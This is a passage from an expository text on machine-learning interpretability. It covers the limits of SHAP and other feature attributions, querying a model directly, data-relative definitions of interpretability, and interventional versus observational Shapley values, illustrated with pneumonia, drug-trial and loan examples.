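Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't settle the user's question. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, but integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* does prove a conflict between desirable properties, and the proof was checked with the Lean proof language. If two equally good models rely on two nearly interchangeable features in opposite orders, a ranking faithful to each model must reverse the features' order from one model to the other. A ranking can be stable only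 if it leaves the pair unranked. Bilodeau and colleagues' result needs neither retraining nor correlated features, and applies even to a single fixed model with one relevant feature.

### What linear models and gradients allow

An obvious objection is that the scores do work for simple models. If the user knows that $g(x) = wx$, the score is

$$\phi_1 = w\,\big(x_1 - \mathbb{E}[X_1]\big)$$

and dividing by the distance from the baseline average recovers $w$. A patient who is older than average and has a positive score for age must have a model whose output rises with age. This works everywhere except at the average itself, where the score is zero whatever $w$ is. The first three functions above were all linear, and they were indistinguishable because the input was at exactly that point.

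Even when a model is additive, attribution scores may not show how its prediction would respond to a changed input. The later pneumonia model was a sum of curves and interaction terms. For a sum of curves, SHAP correctly gives how far each curve at the patient's value is from its average, but this doesn't show whether the curve rises or falls from there. A doctor can see that on the whole graph, so the readable model is much more useful for this purpose than scores calculated from it.

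The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, which isn't complete and describes only infinitesimal changes to the input. For those changes, it correctly gives the direction in which the output moves. Whether the output moves the same way under a change of useful size depends on how fast the slope can change. For example, $g(x) = x - 10x^2$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 0$, so the output rises at first as $x$ increases. But it peaks at $x = 0.05$, returns to zero at 0.1 and falls to −0.2 at 0.2.

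A limit on curvature removes the uncertainty. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit that the feature moves, the direction at $x$ must hold for every change smaller than

$$\delta = \frac{|g'(x)|}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta = 20$ and the slope is 1, so the guarantee ends at 0.05, exactly where the function turns. Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training doesn't push a model towards being locally linear, and that a user given a finished model may have no way to find out how linear it is. The gradient is useless for decision trees because a tree's output is constant within each region and jumps at the boundaries, which makes its slope zero almost everywhere.

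### Worst cases and ordinary models

The theorem is about worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues summarise it as saying that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple model it gets wrong. Whether such counterexamples ever occur in practice remains open. Training selects functions that fit data, and those functions may seldom have the shape of the counterexamples.

How often the sign of a score is misleading depends on the input as well as on the models. Consider $g(x) = ax + bx^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and the baseline is again uniform on [−1, 1]. For inputs above zero, it is natural to take a positive score to mean that the function is rising. This reading is wrong for about 17% of the functions at $x = 1$, about 30% at $x = 0.5$, and about half close to $x = 0$. In this invented population, the scores are therefore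 least useful for the most ordinary inputs, those near the baseline average.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy, calculated SHAP and integrated gradients scores for various features, and used the scores to infer how the output would respond when a feature changed. They then compared these inferences with the networks' behavior. On one dataset, a table of wine measurements, they tested whether the scores could show if the output would rise or fall. On another, the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, they tested whether the scores could show if the output would change at all. The sensitivity and specificity of the inferences were close to what random guessing would achieve.

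High accuracy can hide such a failure. If the output rises in 80% of the test cases, a user who always answers "rising" will be right 80% of the time but will never detect a fall. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the tests' accuracy could exceed 50% because of this imbalance alone, even when the tests did no better than guessing. These experiments are the best answer to the worst-case objection, because nobody designed the networks to make SHAP fail.

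Later tests are somewhat more favorable to the scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) studies Rashomon sets, which are groups of different models that perform about equally well on the same data. One of its checks compares two models' explanations with how sensitive the models are to changes in a feature. About 14% of the pairs that qualified for the check failed it, with similar results for LIME and SHAP. The paper concludes that neither method gets the direction of change entirely right, but that both usually identify the top features correctly. On its wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models on essentially every test input.

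This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Finding the most influential feature across a dataset can be easy when one feature dominates, while predicting how the output responds to a small change in any chosen feature remains hard. If one or two features dominate a model, there is some reason to trust the top of the ranking, but much less reason to trust the sign of a lower-ranked feature's score.

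*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attribution scores with the effects of direct changes inside a language model. It scores signals that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the model's internal activity, so the results may not carry over to input features. Most associations between scores and causal effects disappeared after correcting for the number of tests. Scores for individual cases kept some information about direction, but averaging removed it. The scores located inserted sentiment well above chance but failed to locate deletions.

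How closely the attribution methods agreed with each other did not indicate how closely they matched the effects of the direct changes. This matters for the practitioners in the previous section who compare several methods. In the one-feature example, integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical scores, but neither score shows whether the output would rise or fall if the feature changed.

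### How much a user must already know

If typical models are better behaved than the worst ones, the natural next step is to find out which restrictions make an explanation useful. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, approach this by representing the user's background knowledge as a class of possible functions, $\mathcal{F}$. Once the user sees the prediction at $x_0$, only the functions that make the same prediction remain, a set called $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. An explanation narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also have received that explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some random sample $S$ of other inputs, the smaller set can produce fewer patterns of outputs:

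$$\Pr_{S}\big(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

This requirement is easy to meet, because an explanation passes even if it restricts the model only in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$, provided that inputs have some chance of falling there. If an explanation fails, we can conclude nothing certain from it about the model's outputs on any finite random sample of other inputs. Günther and colleagues proved results for gradients, the common form of SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "age under 23 and normal blood pressure", together with the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same label as $x_0$. A counterfactual is an input that the model labels differently from $x_0$.

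| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, even with a limit on its slope | A limit on how fast the slope can change, as well as on the slope |
| SHAP | A decision tree, or a sum of one-feature trees | A limit on the depth of a single tree |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree | A limit on the tree's depth |
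| Some counterfactual | A decision tree, or a continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | (Informative for all the classes above) | Nothing more |

The results for SHAP depend on how trees divide the inputs. SHAP values at $x_0$ depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. A deep enough tree can isolate each of the other sample points in a region so small that no input in it shares a feature value with $x_0$. The tree can then produce any outputs on the sample and keep the same SHAP values at $x_0$. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ regions, so it can't do this when the sample is too large.

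The nearest counterfactual shows how the model responds to changes in the input, because every input closer to $x_0$ than the counterfactual must have the same label as $x_0$. The software people use in practice searches for a close counterfactual but does not guarantee that it is the nearest, so closer inputs may have a different label. An anchor without exceptions is similarly informative because it establishes the label throughout a region.

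Adding more explanations does not make the uninformative cases informative. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations still leaves the same function classes unrestricted, because changing only a tiny part of a flexible enough function can make it match each explanation. Better presentation also cannot supply information that the scores lack. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave language models the SHAP values behind forecasts of a household's electricity use. One of the five tasks was to predict whether the forecast would go higher, go lower or stay similar if the inputs changed. Adding well-written prose explanations of the scores did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

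One weakness of Günther and colleagues' definition as a practical guide is that it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty, whereas most people would be content with a conclusion that is very probably right. A SHAP score could make "rising" more likely without ruling out any function. The researchers leave a probabilistic version for future work. They don't regard uninformative explanations as useless, since a hint can be enough when someone is exploring data or debugging code, but they object to relying on such explanations in high-risk decisions. For those decisions, they recommend that whoever supplies an explanation also supply information about the model's complexity or stability.

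Analysts often use SHAP in a related way, to discard features with a low global score, and this use can be repaired. Averaging over a dataset avoids the problem at $x_1 = 0$ above, because $g(x) = x$ gets nonzero scores at other inputs. But *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function that clearly depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every point in the data. The data lie on a ring, and SHAP combines feature values from different points, which produces inputs off the ring. The function's behaviour at those inputs cancels the feature's scores on the ring.

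They proved that a feature is safe to discard if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features take individually, including combinations that never occur together. An approximate version of the result applies when the average absolute SHAP value is small but not zero. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data table separately, runs Kernel SHAP on the shuffled table and averages the absolute scores. This average shows whether the model uses the feature anywhere, but finding out how a small change would affect one prediction requires another method.

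### Running the model again

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. If the question is whether the output would be higher with $x_1$ at 0.1 instead of 0, one extra run gives the exact answer. To learn how the pneumonia model's prediction depends on the asthma feature, a user can switch that feature off and compare the two outputs.

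Questions about a whole range take more runs, because the output might be unchanged at the points someone happens to try and different in between. Suppose that the output can change by at most $L$ for each unit the feature moves, and that somewhere within $\delta$ of $x_1$ it differs from $f(x)$ by at least $\varepsilon$. Moving from that point back towards $x_1$, the output must stay different from $f(x)$ over a distance of at least $\varepsilon/L$. A random query from the range, which has length $2\delta$, therefore detects the difference with probability at least $q = \varepsilon/(2L\delta)$. After $n$ independent queries,

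$$\text{Spec} = 1, \qquad \text{Sens} \ge 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The specificity is perfect because a flat function never produces a different output. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, $q$ is 0.4, and five queries detect the variation at least 92% of the time. Ten queries raise this to 99.4%. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee of the same form.

The theorem about attribution didn't assume the limit on the rate of change that querying relies on, but adding it wouldn't help attribution scores. The functions $x$, 0 and $-x$ never change faster than 1 per unit, and they still receive the same score. Querying has the advantage because it collects outputs from inside the range the user cares about. Saving computation isn't a strong argument for SHAP either, since Kernel SHAP also runs the model many times.

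Many more queries are needed when many features can change together. If a difference appeared in a fraction 0.4 of the range along each of ten features, it would appear in only $0.4^{10}$, or roughly 1 in 10,000, of the ten-dimensional neighbourhood. Detecting it 92% of the time would then take about 24,000 queries, compared with five for one feature. That many queries might take seconds for a small model of patient data but be expensive for a large language model. Without a value for $L$, which is rarely known for a neural network, identical outputs are evidence that the function is flat but don't guarantee it.

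Attribution retains a role in deciding what to query. A person facing thousands of pixels or words can't test every combination, and a ranking that is often right about the top features is a sensible place to begin. The queries can then check it. Madsen and colleagues build such a check into their definition of a faithful attribution. The change in output that the scores predict, $\hat{\Delta}$, must be within a chosen tolerance $\xi$ of the change that occurs when someone actually alters the input:

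$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

They add that the altered input must be of a kind the model encountered in training. This second condition also limits direct querying. If someone changes a patient's age from 80 to 19 but leaves a long history of age-related illness in place, the model will still return a number. That number correctly shows how the model responds to the changed input, even though no patient in the training data resembled the one in the query.

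## Interpreting a model relative to its data, its question and its use

Rerunning the pneumonia model with the asthma feature switched off shows exactly how that feature affects the model's output. A hospital deciding on admissions also needs to know why asthmatic patients survived, what question it wants answered and how it plans to use the scores. These facts lie outside the model, but interpretability in the broader sense includes them.

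### Three relations

A feature attribution depends on a model, a baseline and an input. To define the broader sense of interpretation with similar precision, let $f$ be the model, $D$ its training data together with the process that produced them, $Q$ someone's question and $U$ the use they have in mind. An interpretation of $f$ is an answer to $Q$ that follows from $f$ and facts about $D$, and that stays true under the conditions of $U$. The data, the question or the use matters in a given case if changing it alone, with the function held fixed, changes the correct answer.

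The meaning of a model's scores depends on its training data. In the pneumonia database, for example, a heart rate of 0 meant normal or missing. If the same function had been learned from a database in which 0 meant that the heart had stopped, the score for "heart rate = 0" would apply to a different group of patients.

The question can change the explanation even when the data stay the same. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*, built a model of footballers' market value and applied it to one goalkeeper, whose rating for reflexes was 82. The SHAP score for this rating was large and positive when the player was compared with all footballers, smaller but still positive when he was compared with other goalkeepers, and negative when he was compared with the most valuable goalkeepers. All three scores are correct. The first helps explain why he is worth more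 than a typical footballer, and the last shows where he falls short of the most valuable goalkeepers.

The same thing happened with a loan applicant. When Woźnica and colleagues compared the applicant with all customers, or with those who had repaid, monthly income was the most important feature. When they compared the applicant with people who had defaulted, income mattered less than late payments and the share of available credit in use. The score for credit use also changed sign.

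*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) uses counterfactuals to illustrate how the value of an explanation depends on its use. Someone who wants recourse, meaning changes they could make to get a different decision, can't use a counterfactual in which they are ten years younger. Someone who wants to contest the decision may need that counterfactual, because it could be evidence of age discrimination. Freiesleben and König conclude that no single technique can serve every purpose, and they advise researchers to drop a technique if they can't think of a context where it would help someone.

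Use and question are often linked, but people can ask the same question and use the answer differently. The insurer and the hospital might both ask how likely a pneumonia patient is to die, but only the hospital would change the patient's care because of the answer.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. The definition doesn't mention data or use, but both are part of their account of why people need interpretability. They trace the need to incompletely formalized problems, in which the formal objective leaves out part of what people want. One example is a clinical system that optimizes cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Other examples are safety,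 where nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, and fairness, which may be too abstract to encode fully.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it. Error bars on the pneumonia model's predictions would not have accounted for the gap between the risk of dying in hospital and the risk of dying at home. Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanation is unnecessary where there is no such gap or where mistakes have no serious consequences, and they mention postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples.

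This explains well why a low test error can't answer every question about a model, but it doesn't show that an explanation will reveal whatever the test error misses. Doctors caught the problem with the asthma rule because they could see that its direction was wrong. They could easily have accepted an equally misleading rule that was medically plausible.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, put data and audience into the definition itself. For them, interpretable machine learning is the use of models for "the extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". They judge an interpretation by three criteria:

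- Predictive accuracy is how well the model approximates the relationships in the data.
- Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation method captures what the model has learned.
- Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into the problem they chose.

A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of the same genomics model, although these should be consistent with each other. The balance between the criteria also varies. Murdoch and colleagues say that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy when someone checks a model for fairness.

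Most technical work on feature attribution concerns descriptive accuracy, but an accurately described model can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The pneumonia model predicted well and anyone could read its asthma term without error, so its predictive and descriptive accuracy were both high. "Asthma lowers the risk of death" was still the wrong conclusion for admissions. Murdoch and colleagues allow for this kind of mistake, warning that a mismatch between the collected data and the population of interest will carry over into the model. Neither accuracy measure would detect it, so someone has to ask how the data came about.

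Yu, one of Murdoch's co-authors, has since helped extend the framework. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades interpretation methods in five tiers, each requiring stronger evidence than the one below. The lowest tier replaces average accuracy with several measures across important subgroups, and ties relevance to the system's purpose and the workflow around it. The highest tier requires someone to act on an interpretation and confirm a good result in the real world. Accuracy by subgroup probably wouldn't have revealed the asthma problem, because the model could be right about asthmatic patients as long as they were in hospital. A real-world test would have revealed it, but Cooper and colleagues rejected such a trial as unethical.

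### When a score has an interpretation

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, ask what connects a score to a question. They regard attributions as statistics of functions. An attribution condenses a function into a few numbers, much as a mean condenses a dataset into one. In their terminology, a statistic has an interpretation if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear.

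Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an intuitive concept, because the concept isn't mathematical. Bordt and colleagues describe two arguments that come close:

- In a convergence argument, several attempts to formalize the concept turn out to be equivalent. This happened in the 1930s with computability, when very different definitions picked out the same functions.
- In an argument by derivation, someone lists the properties that any formalization should have and proves that only one candidate has them all. Cox's theorem does this for the idea that probabilities represent degrees of belief.

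Feature attribution methods fail the convergence test. They all address the question of which features are important for a prediction but give very different scores, so they can't all be formalizing the same concept. Bordt and colleagues call this "divergence" and conclude that the methods lack an interpretation. Counterfactuals pass because they answer the clear question of what would have to change to get a different prediction. The generalization error, which is the error a model is expected to make on new cases, also passes.

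The argument works well against the word "important" but less well against individual methods. Single removal, for example, measures how much of the output would disappear without one feature. That question is as clear as the counterfactual one, so single removal seems to meet the definition, provided that nobody calls the result importance in general.

Shapley values are a harder case. Lundberg and Lee prove that they are the only additive feature attributions that satisfy a certain set of properties, but the proof doesn't settle what it means for a feature to be absent. Few people also want to know a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added.

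As the one-feature models showed, it isn't enough for methods to converge. They have to converge on something that a person wants to know. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) object that many methods have no such target. LIME's designers, for example, did not define which features it should highlight, so "important" came to mean whatever the algorithm highlighted.

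Bordt and colleagues recommend that researchers stop asking whether a model is interpretable and instead ask which specific questions they can answer with it. For example, the curves of a generalized additive model don't show whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in deployment. A fairness measure would be more useful for that.

### One function, two training sets

A thought experiment separates the function from everything else. A model predicts a patient's chance of recovery from two yes-or-no features, whether the patient received a certain drug ($t$) and whether the illness is severe ($s$):

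$$f(t, s) = 0.5 + 0.2t - 0.3s$$

One team trained this model on data from a trial in which a coin toss decided who got the drug. The drug raised each patient's chance of recovery by 0.2, and the team wants to use the model to decide whom to treat. Another team trained a model on a hospital's records to forecast how many beds will become free. The drug had no effect there, but doctors gave it to patients who were otherwise fit, and those patients were 0.2 more likely to recover anyway. The records don't include fitness. With enough data, both teams end up with the same function.

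For a severely ill patient who received the drug, the output is 0.4. Relative to a baseline of an untreated patient with a mild illness, the drug scores +0.2 and severity scores −0.3 in both models. Single removal, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give these scores, as they agree for any model that adds a separate term for each feature.

The match between the two models also holds beyond this simple example. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that two models with equal outputs for every possible input get equal scores from methods that replace features with values from a shared baseline. Researchers call this property, which some attribution methods lack, implementation invariance because the scores depend on the function and not on how someone built it.

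Whether the two models have the same interpretation depends on the question. Both give the same answer, 0.2, when the question is what the software would output if the patient had not received the drug. But when the question is whether to give the drug, the answer should be yes for the trial and no for the hospital. The hospital's model can still forecast the need for beds well, because that only requires doctors to keep prescribing as before. If administrators used it to choose treatments, they would give the drug to frail patients who gain nothing from it.

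An obvious remedy is to use each model's own training data as its baseline. Suppose that half of the trial patients received the drug and half were severely ill. At the hospital 80% received it and 20% were severely ill, and in both places the two features are independent of each other. The scores for the same patient are then:

| Baseline | Trial model: drug, severity | Hospital model: drug, severity |
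|---|---|---|
| Untreated patient with a mild illness | +0.20, −0.30 | +0.20, −0.30 |
| The model's own training data | +0.10, −0.15 | +0.04, −0.24 |

The scores now differ, but the difference doesn't show whether the drug works. The drug scores lower at the hospital because most patients there received it, and an effective drug would also have scored +0.04. The new baseline is useful for comparing this patient with others at the hospital. Severe illness is rarer there, so it makes the patient stand out more.

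Now suppose that the hospital also treated half of its patients, and that half of all its patients were severely ill. Both models then give +0.10 and −0.15. The two datasets contain the same mix of features and outcomes, so no calculation on the models or the recorded data could distinguish them. The only remaining difference is that the drug was assigned by coin flip in one place and by doctors in the other. $D$ therefore has to include the process that produced the data as well as the data themselves.

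Haufe and colleagues describe another case in which identical weights have different meanings. With one dataset the weights combine independent evidence, and with another they use a feature unrelated to the target to cancel noise. Haufe and colleagues conclude that nobody can meaningfully interpret a model's behaviour without knowing the correlations or causal structure in its training data. That seems too strong if the question is only what the software would output, but it holds for the treatment decision.

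Real models seldom agree on every input. More often they agree on realistic inputs and differ on unrealistic ones, so attribution methods that create unrealistic combinations of features can give them different scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found, across 93,510 comparisons, that models with equivalent predictions can have quite different attributions if they belong to different classes, such as trees and linear models. In one experiment with identical training data, attributions agreed perfectly within a class (a correlation of 1.000) but often conflicted across classes.

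### Is the concept too broad?

A definition of interpretability that includes how doctors prescribed a drug is very broad. Murdoch and colleagues concede that interpretability in its most general form is not substantially different from data science and applied statistics. To avoid this overlap, they limit their definition to knowledge that people extract with machine learning models. Bordt and colleagues welcome the comparison with statistics. Statisticians have long seen people misread even simple numbers, such as p-values, and they train students to use such numbers. Bordt and colleagues think that most explanation methods also need expert users.

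Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue in *Beyond Model Interpretability* that interpreting a model's outputs in some ethically significant domains could require a socio-structural explanation as well as the usual explanations of how the model works.

The breadth of this definition is a drawback, because nobody can build or test a method for interpretation in general. A programmer who writes SHAP software can't know how a hospital assigned its drugs. But the definition requires only the facts that could change the answer to a particular question. Forecasting bed demand doesn't require knowing why treated patients recovered more often, as long as the pattern lasts. A model therefore can't be interpretable in the broader sense by itself, since the same function can support an answer for one person but not for another.

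In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that the concept is worth having. The word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so they can't judge whether a technical property captures it. People also usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination. Krishnan argues that it would be better to discuss these aims directly, because treating interpretability as the problem rather than one possible solution makes other solutions easy to overlook.

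Krishnan's advice to pursue an aim directly is good for many aims. Someone worried that a lender discriminates can compare its decisions across groups without interpreting the model, and Bordt and colleagues also recommend measuring fairness directly. The asthma case supports Krishnan less. The team wanted safe admissions but couldn't test for safety directly without a dangerous trial, and nobody would have known to check asthma in particular if the rule hadn't been readable. Pursuing an aim directly works when people know which failure to look for and have data that would reveal it. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument is about situations where people lack that knowledge or data.

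Krishnan's proposal to replace "Is this model interpretable?" with "Can we justify this decision?" is less opposed to the broader sense of interpretability than it may appear. It drops the word "interpretable" but brings in a question and a use, two of the three things to which the broader sense relates a model.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reply that we shouldn't give up on defining the term just because other solutions exist. They distinguish explaining from interpreting. An explanation connects the thing to be explained with whatever explains it, for instance by deducing a network's output from its weights and input. If that deduction were a million steps longer, it would still be an explanation, though it may be too long for anyone to understand. On this view, neural networks are already explainable. Interpreting means turning an explanation into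 one that is easier to understand, perhaps by approximating it or restricting it to a single case.

This clears up a common confusion, since complexity can make an explanation hard to understand without preventing one from existing. It also allows an interpretation to include facts about the data. In one example, an explanation mentions a variable $v$, and the interpretation replaces it with "radiologically white tissue". Someone had to investigate how the system was set up to learn what $v$ stood for.

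Ease of understanding is the wrong test for the drug model. The sum 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.4 is a complete explanation of the output and is very easy to understand, but a doctor who follows it still doesn't know whether the drug works.

### Definitions from 2026

Recent papers still define interpretability differently. Several define it by how well a person can understand the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes it as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. This definition includes the training procedure but doesn't mention the model's use. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an event. What counts as meaningful depends on the observer's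 task and background knowledge.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reserve "interpretable" for transparent models that developers and domain experts can understand directly, and whose variables and mechanisms fit essential scientific knowledge of the field. The later pneumonia model would arguably not count as interpretable under this definition because its asthma term conflicts with medical knowledge, even though people could find the conflict only because they could read the model.

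Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, want a single formal definition that people can test. They object that existing definitions provide neither a way to verify interpretability nor principles for designing interpretable models. Their main condition, inference equivariance, is that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs:

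$$\tau_Y \circ P = P_h \circ \tau_X$$

Here $P$ is the model, $P_h$ is the user's mental model, and $\tau_X$ and $\tau_Y$ translate inputs and outputs into terms the user understands. Running the model and translating its output must give the same result as translating the input and letting the user predict.

Checking this for every input is feasible only for tiny models, since there are $2^{100}$ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add three conditions. The model must compress its input to the information that matters for the task, its concepts must mean the same as the user's, and it must have a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear one for someone who thinks in linear terms. Ordinary feature attribution fails the compression condition because it scores the original inputs and doesn't guarantee a smaller set of variables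 that contains all the relevant information.

An advantage of the definition is that two people could check a model against it and agree on the result. But the trial model and the hospital model in the final version of the thought experiment must get the same result, because their function, features and mix of data are identical. The definition formalizes what it takes to follow a model and predict its output, and a user could do both without knowing whether to prescribe the drug.

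Other papers define success by what people do with the results. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call work actionable if its insights about a model lead people to make decisions that serve goals outside interpretability research and that they would not have made without those insights. They ask researchers to name a goal and an audience, since a clinician, a developer and a policymaker can act on different things. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough.

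Actionability alone would be a poor standard, because an action can be useless, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that doesn't work. Orgad and colleagues deal with this by grading work both on how concrete its proposals are and on validation, meaning evidence that the action led to a meaningful outcome. They also defend exploratory research that recommends no action yet, arguing that later work can build on it.

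Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, concentrate on the question. Researchers often find that a pattern of activity inside a language model predicts a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and then describe the pattern as the behaviour's cause. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to specify the estimand, which is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. They also ask them to state which interventions the claim covers and which rival hypotheses the evidence doesn't distinguish.

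Their analogy is two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. Similarly, running the trial and hospital models on more inputs won't distinguish them, but asking the doctors how they chose whom to treat might.

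## How the training data change what an attribution means

In the drug example, whether patients received the drug was independent of how ill they were, but features in real data are seldom independent of each other. Older people, for instance, tend to have higher blood pressure. Relations like this change the scores that some attribution methods produce. They can also change what a score means, because predicting the target well sometimes requires a feature that is unrelated to it.

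### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Calculating Shapley values requires an output for every incomplete set of features, so the absent features have to get their values from somewhere. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two ways to supply them. Interventional Shapley values draw the absent features from their own distribution, whatever the values of the present ones. Observational Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the present values:

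$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for the values of the features in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ for random values of the others. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is much easier to compute.

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and the input (1, 1). Suppose that both features have a standard normal distribution (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1) and a correlation of 0.8. The outputs for the four sets of features are:

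| Features present | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ is present without $x_1$. Among cases with $x_2 = 1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.8, so the expected output in the observational version is 0.8. The interventional version doesn't use the correlation, so its expected output is 0.

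In the interventional column, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so the scores are (1, 0). In the observational column, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.6. The other feature gets 0.4, although changing it would never change the output. If the features were independent, both versions would give (1, 0).

Some researchers regard the 0.4 as an error and have proposed a condition called Dummy, which requires any feature the function ignores to score zero. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index (BMI). BMI's interventional score was zero, as Dummy requires, but its observational score was not, and including BMI in the explanation reduced the scores of the other features. Observational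 scores therefore depend on which features the analyst lists, as well as on the model.

A model can depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its builders removed, because other features carry the same information. Chen and colleagues see observational scores as a way to reveal this dependence, though they acknowledge that a plain correlation analysis could also reveal it.

"Interventional" here means changing the model's inputs, not changing anything in the world. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) propose a version that accounts for real-world effects. If a model of bike rentals uses only the temperature, their method still gives the season some credit, because the season affects the temperature. If a model of hotel bookings uses only the season, the temperature gets no credit, because it doesn't affect the season. Observational values credit the unused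 feature in both cases, because the season and the temperature are correlated whichever one the model uses.

### Explaining a loan and finding genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. An attribution can be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and the choice depends on what someone wants to know.

Their example of the former is a person who was refused a bank loan. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict whether borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them to their averages, in that order. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

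This result was close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its weight times its distance from the average. That is how much the model's sum changes when someone sets the feature to its average, so no other ranking could do better on the test. Observational scores give some credit to correlated features with little or no weight, and changing those has little effect on the prediction. The experiment is still a fair illustration, because a rejected applicant wants to know about this bank's model rather than borrowers in general.

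For the other case, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the activity of 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, a linear method that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by observational score recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional score, and both did better than a random order. When the Lasso drops a relevant gene in favour of a correlated one, the dropped gene's interventional score is zero, but its observational score is still nonzero.

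Observational scores also assign importance to genes that merely correlate with a relevant one. That is acceptable if the ranking is a list of candidates for laboratory tests, but reading it as a list of causes would be a mistake.

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the attribution method. An elastic net, a linear method that spreads weight across correlated features, recovered more of the true genes with interventional scores than the Lasso did. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation for the Lasso took six hours.

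### Inputs unlike the training data

Interventional scores require the model's outputs for combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, $x_1 = 1$ usually comes with an $x_2$ near 0.8. Drawing $x_2$ from its own distribution gives a value below −2 about once in 44 draws, but among real cases with $x_1 = 1$, such a value would occur less than twice in a million. The model returns an output for these inputs, but its training did nothing to make that output sensible.

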